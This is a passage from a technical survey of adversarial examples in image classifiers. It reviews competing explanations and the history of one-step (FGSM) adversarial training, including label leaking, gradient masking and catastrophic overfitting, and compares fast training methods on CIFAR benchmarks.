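The √n scaling and boundary tilting both concern the directions in which a model is sensitive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these directions correspond to real patterns in photographs that help to predict the label but that people do not notice. A tiny change to a photograph can reverse these patterns. To test this, they altered training images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the new network classified ordinary test photographs much better than chance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and extended the findings.

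This accounts for transfer without relying on linearity, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn the same fragile patterns. It would also explain much of the 84.6% agreement between softmax regression and the maxout network. But the two explanations are compatible. A linear model can rely on thousands of faint patterns, each slightly useful, and FGSM can reverse them all at once. In that case the data determine which patterns matter, and near-linearity explains why small changes to them add up and why one gradient is enough to find them. Still, the 2014 claim that linearity is the *primary* cause becomes harder to defend.

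*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that superposition causes adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and a change to one leaks into others. An attacker could then produce a large false signal for one feature by slightly changing many others. This is also compatible with the linear explanation, because the leaks add up as the small contributions of pixels do. But the paper recommends reducing the overlap between features rather than making the network less linear.

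The newest proposal concerns the regions of image space that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the "cat" region. They then estimate its dimension with the participation ratio,

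(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the sample along its principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction, and equals the number of inputs if they vary equally in all of them.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues mainly compare 3,060 with 20, but the 20 comes from a different measure, which gives at least 500 for the network. They argue that a region filling nearly every dimension passes close to every image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. In the lowest-dimensional regions, some images that began as noise became recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

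The correlation is striking, but the method may produce part of it. Random noise varies about equally in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, each noise image needs only a slight change to become a confident "cat", so the finished samples are still mostly noise and span nearly the full number of dimensions. The high ratio could therefore be as much a result of the vulnerability as a cause of it.

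The linear explanation would also predict large class regions. A linear classifier divides all of image space with flat boundaries, so every class gets a full-dimensional region, most of it far from any real image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested their MNIST models on 10,000 images of pure noise. The maxout network assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence to 98.35% of them, softmax regression to 59.8%, and the RBF network to none. Salvatore and colleagues nevertheless doubt the linear explanation, because it does not easily explain why iterative attacks work better than FGSM. That is a good objection to the idea that networks are linear throughout the box, but not to the weaker idea that they are linear enough for one step to fool them often.

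## Training on one-step attacks, and how it fails

An attack that costs a single gradient is cheap enough to run on every training image. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with modest benefits, but their slow optimizer made large experiments impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack the training images afresh at every step, against the current weights, and minimized

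½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

The training loss is the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the attacked image. Equal weighting was the researchers' first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other.

### What the objective penalizes

For logistic regression, the second half has an exact formula. Call the two classes y = 1 and y = −1, let b be the constant added to the score, and let ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The ordinary loss is then ζ(−y(wᵀx + b)). To raise it, FGSM pushes the score away from the correct class with the perturbation −εy · sign(w), which changes the score by −εy‖w‖₁. Since y² = 1, the loss on the attacked image is

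ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)).

(The 2014 paper prints ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1, that formula would have the attack lower the loss.)

This looks like ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside ζ. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 2. If the model badly misclassifies an image, with y(wᵀx + b) = −5, the attack raises the loss by 1.99. If the model is right by a narrow margin of 1, the loss rises by 1.00, and at a margin of 10 it rises by only 0.0003. Weight decay with coefficient ε would add 2 in every case. The adversarial penalty therefore fades once the model classifies the training images confidently, but it worsens underfitting in a model that cannot fit them.

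Weight decay is even harsher when there are many classes, because it treats every class score as if an attacker could change it independently, whereas one perturbation rarely aligns with the weights of every class. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully with ε = 0.25. When they applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve generalization.

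For a deep network there is only an approximate version. The tangent predicts that FGSM will raise the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Putting this into the objective gives

½J + ½(J + ε‖g‖₁) = J + (ε/2)‖g‖₁,

so, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved, training on half clean and half FGSM images amounts to penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient when ε is small. That is a sensible thing to penalize, because it makes the loss less steep. But the objective contains the actual loss at the attacked image, which equals the tangent's prediction only while the network stays nearly linear.

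### Early success on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first reported that adversarial training lowered a maxout network's test error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, which on its own caused overfitting and raised the error to 1.14%. Adding adversarial training reduced the larger network's error to an average of 0.782% over five runs. This was the best result reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

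The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The FGSM error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by plus or minus ε at random, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. This fits the linear argument, in which random changes mostly cancel.

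FGSM examples made for the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made for that network itself. This result looks more worrying in hindsight, because an attacker normally does better with the target's own gradient than with another network's.

### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with one-step attacks. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images, made by taking a single step towards the least likely label. They drew a new ε for every image because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

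| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the correct label | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The network resisted the one-step attack almost completely but became essentially no more resistant to iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without success.

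Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet, whereas it had risen on MNIST. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset but hurts on ImageNet, where networks already underfit the training data. A deeper network lost only 0.6 points.

When they trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, the network was more accurate on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In logistic regression, the extreme case, the pattern FGSM adds depends only on the label. A flexible enough network can learn to predict the label from such patterns. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps. Label leaking also occurred in the 2014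 MNIST network, but for at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

### Low loss without robustness

Label leaking does not explain the failure against iterative attacks, because the network in the table trained on steps towards the *least likely* label. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust throughout the box or by having a loss that curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. The three-pixel example with the bent loss shows the second possibility. FGSM lowered the loss there, so one-step training would have nothing to correct.

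They found evidence of this kind of gradient masking in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after one step with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flat.

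Even the ordinary network's figures are low, but one-step training clearly made the linear approximation worse.

Training on one-step attacks also left the network exposed to attackers who had no access to it. Kurakin and colleagues had hoped the network would be safe from such attackers, because iterative examples seldom transferred between networks. Tramèr and colleagues transferred one-step examples instead. With a perturbation size of 16/256, examples made from the trained network's own gradient caused a 26.6% error rate, while those made for an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3%. The same anomaly had appeared on a smaller scale with MNIST.

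Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. The method improved resistance to transferred attacks, and one of the resulting networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. It suited cases where attackers had no access to the network, but the dependable choice against attackers with access was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, in which each extra attack step adds a forward and backward pass to every update.

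### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works well at first and then fails abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe one such run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This sudden loss of robustness is called catastrophic overfitting, and it looks like an improvement to anyone who measures only accuracy under FGSM.

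They also measured gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η)),

where η is a random point in the box. It equals 1 if the loss is exactly linear and is near 0 if the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The network had started training with an alignment of 0.85, in keeping with the theorems on random networks. FGSM training therefore begins in conditions where the linear approximation is good, and works until training itself destroys them.

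Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image. One filter became an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise, so even small random changes switched many of its ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

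#### Random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named the phenomenon in *Fast is better than free*, postponed it by giving FGSM a random start and clipping the result back into the box. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 0.00% without the random start and 44.01% with it. Lengthening the step to 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but at 16/255 accuracy collapsed again.

An exact verification method confirmed the robustness on small MNIST networks, proving that 96.8% of test images were safe from every perturbation up to 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training also brought one CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts needed about 17 minutes to reach that level, although it reached 50.69% with longer training.

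*Fast is better than free* attributes the improvement to the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD training to use only corners of the box, as plain FGSM does, and robust accuracy stayed the same (50.6% against 50.5%). They argued that random starts help because they make the perturbations shorter, and a linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. For a step of size α, the typical Euclidean length is

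√n · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about the length of a plain FGSM perturbation of 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% from random starts. Both runs used early stopping, which keeps the weights from before any collapse. The similar accuracy is strong evidence that the randomness itself was unnecessary. It also explains why random starts prevented collapse only up to ε = 9/255, with training collapsing at 10/255.

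#### GradAlign

If poor alignment causes the collapse, training can penalize poor alignment directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a multiple of 1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η)) to the loss. It prevented the collapse in their experiments even at ε = 32/255, which supports their diagnosis. However, it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training because it requires differentiating a gradient. Its success may also depend on the training settings. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at ε = 16/255.

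### New explanations in 2026

*SORA* reports that a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 can resist FGSM at 6/255 yet fail at 2/255, so it has adapted to a narrow range of step sizes. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed something similar when they trained with a fixed ε. As a remedy, SORA varies the step size at random and shortens the steps when the loss starts to curve. To detect this curvature, it compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which the weight update can supply with little extra computation. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

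Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone plants in a network by training it on images with a secret trigger. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain weak patterns specific to each class, and that the collapsed network classifies attacked images by these patterns. This is close to label leaking. As evidence, they report that when they discouraged perturbations from resembling the average for their class, training at ε = 16/255 ended with 34% accuracy under ten steps of PGD instead of 0%. But in their plots, the perturbations of different classes overlap almost completely after the collapse, and they concede that for one of their two training methods the class patterns are only a small part of the perturbation.

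The comparison suggested useful remedies. One epoch of training on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, restored collapsed networks, though they tended to collapse again. A penalty on unusually large weights worked better and kept all three runs stable at 16/255.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights in much finer detail. Robustness collapsed within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Pan also kept a moving average of the weights, updated after every batch as

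w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.

Over 100 batches spanning the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46%.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Since the loss hardly changes along this path, gradient descent does little to move the weights back to the robust ones. This is a better explanation of why networks stay collapsed than of why they collapse. Pan suggests that the weights drift at random, but accepts that the drift has a consistent direction under plain FGSM training, and does not explain that direction. The account is compatible with the earlier one based on local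 linearity, since the one-step and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

### How close fast training has come

Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and to replace the current weights with the averaged ones whenever that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by a single epoch. The average had also deteriorated by then, and the network finished with 7.9% robust accuracy instead of 50.6%. The method also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, which helps keep the average robust. Plain FGSM training with resets alone reached only 38.3% robust accuracy.

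*FastAT Benchmark*, which Pan co-wrote, allows a comparison with earlier methods. It trains networks with over twenty of them, using the same architecture, data and number of epochs. For each run, it keeps the weights that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapses late can still score well. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four strong attacks, at ε = 8/255. NuAT penalizes differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.

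| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 |

The best fast methods now match PGD training with roughly half the computation or less. A fair comparison requires PGD training with averaged weights, because without them it scores only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, and many fast methods would appear to beat it easily.

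These methods are still unreliable. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst in the benchmark on CIFAR-100. With random starts, results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of more than 5 points between runs. Pan's own method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets. With resets enabled, none of four collapsed, but such a small sample is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Only one of those four runs needed a reset, and none did on CIFAR-100, so the method's success there came from its other parts. The reset safeguard can also miss failures. One network still did well against PGD on the held-out images after it had lost most of its robustness on the test set.
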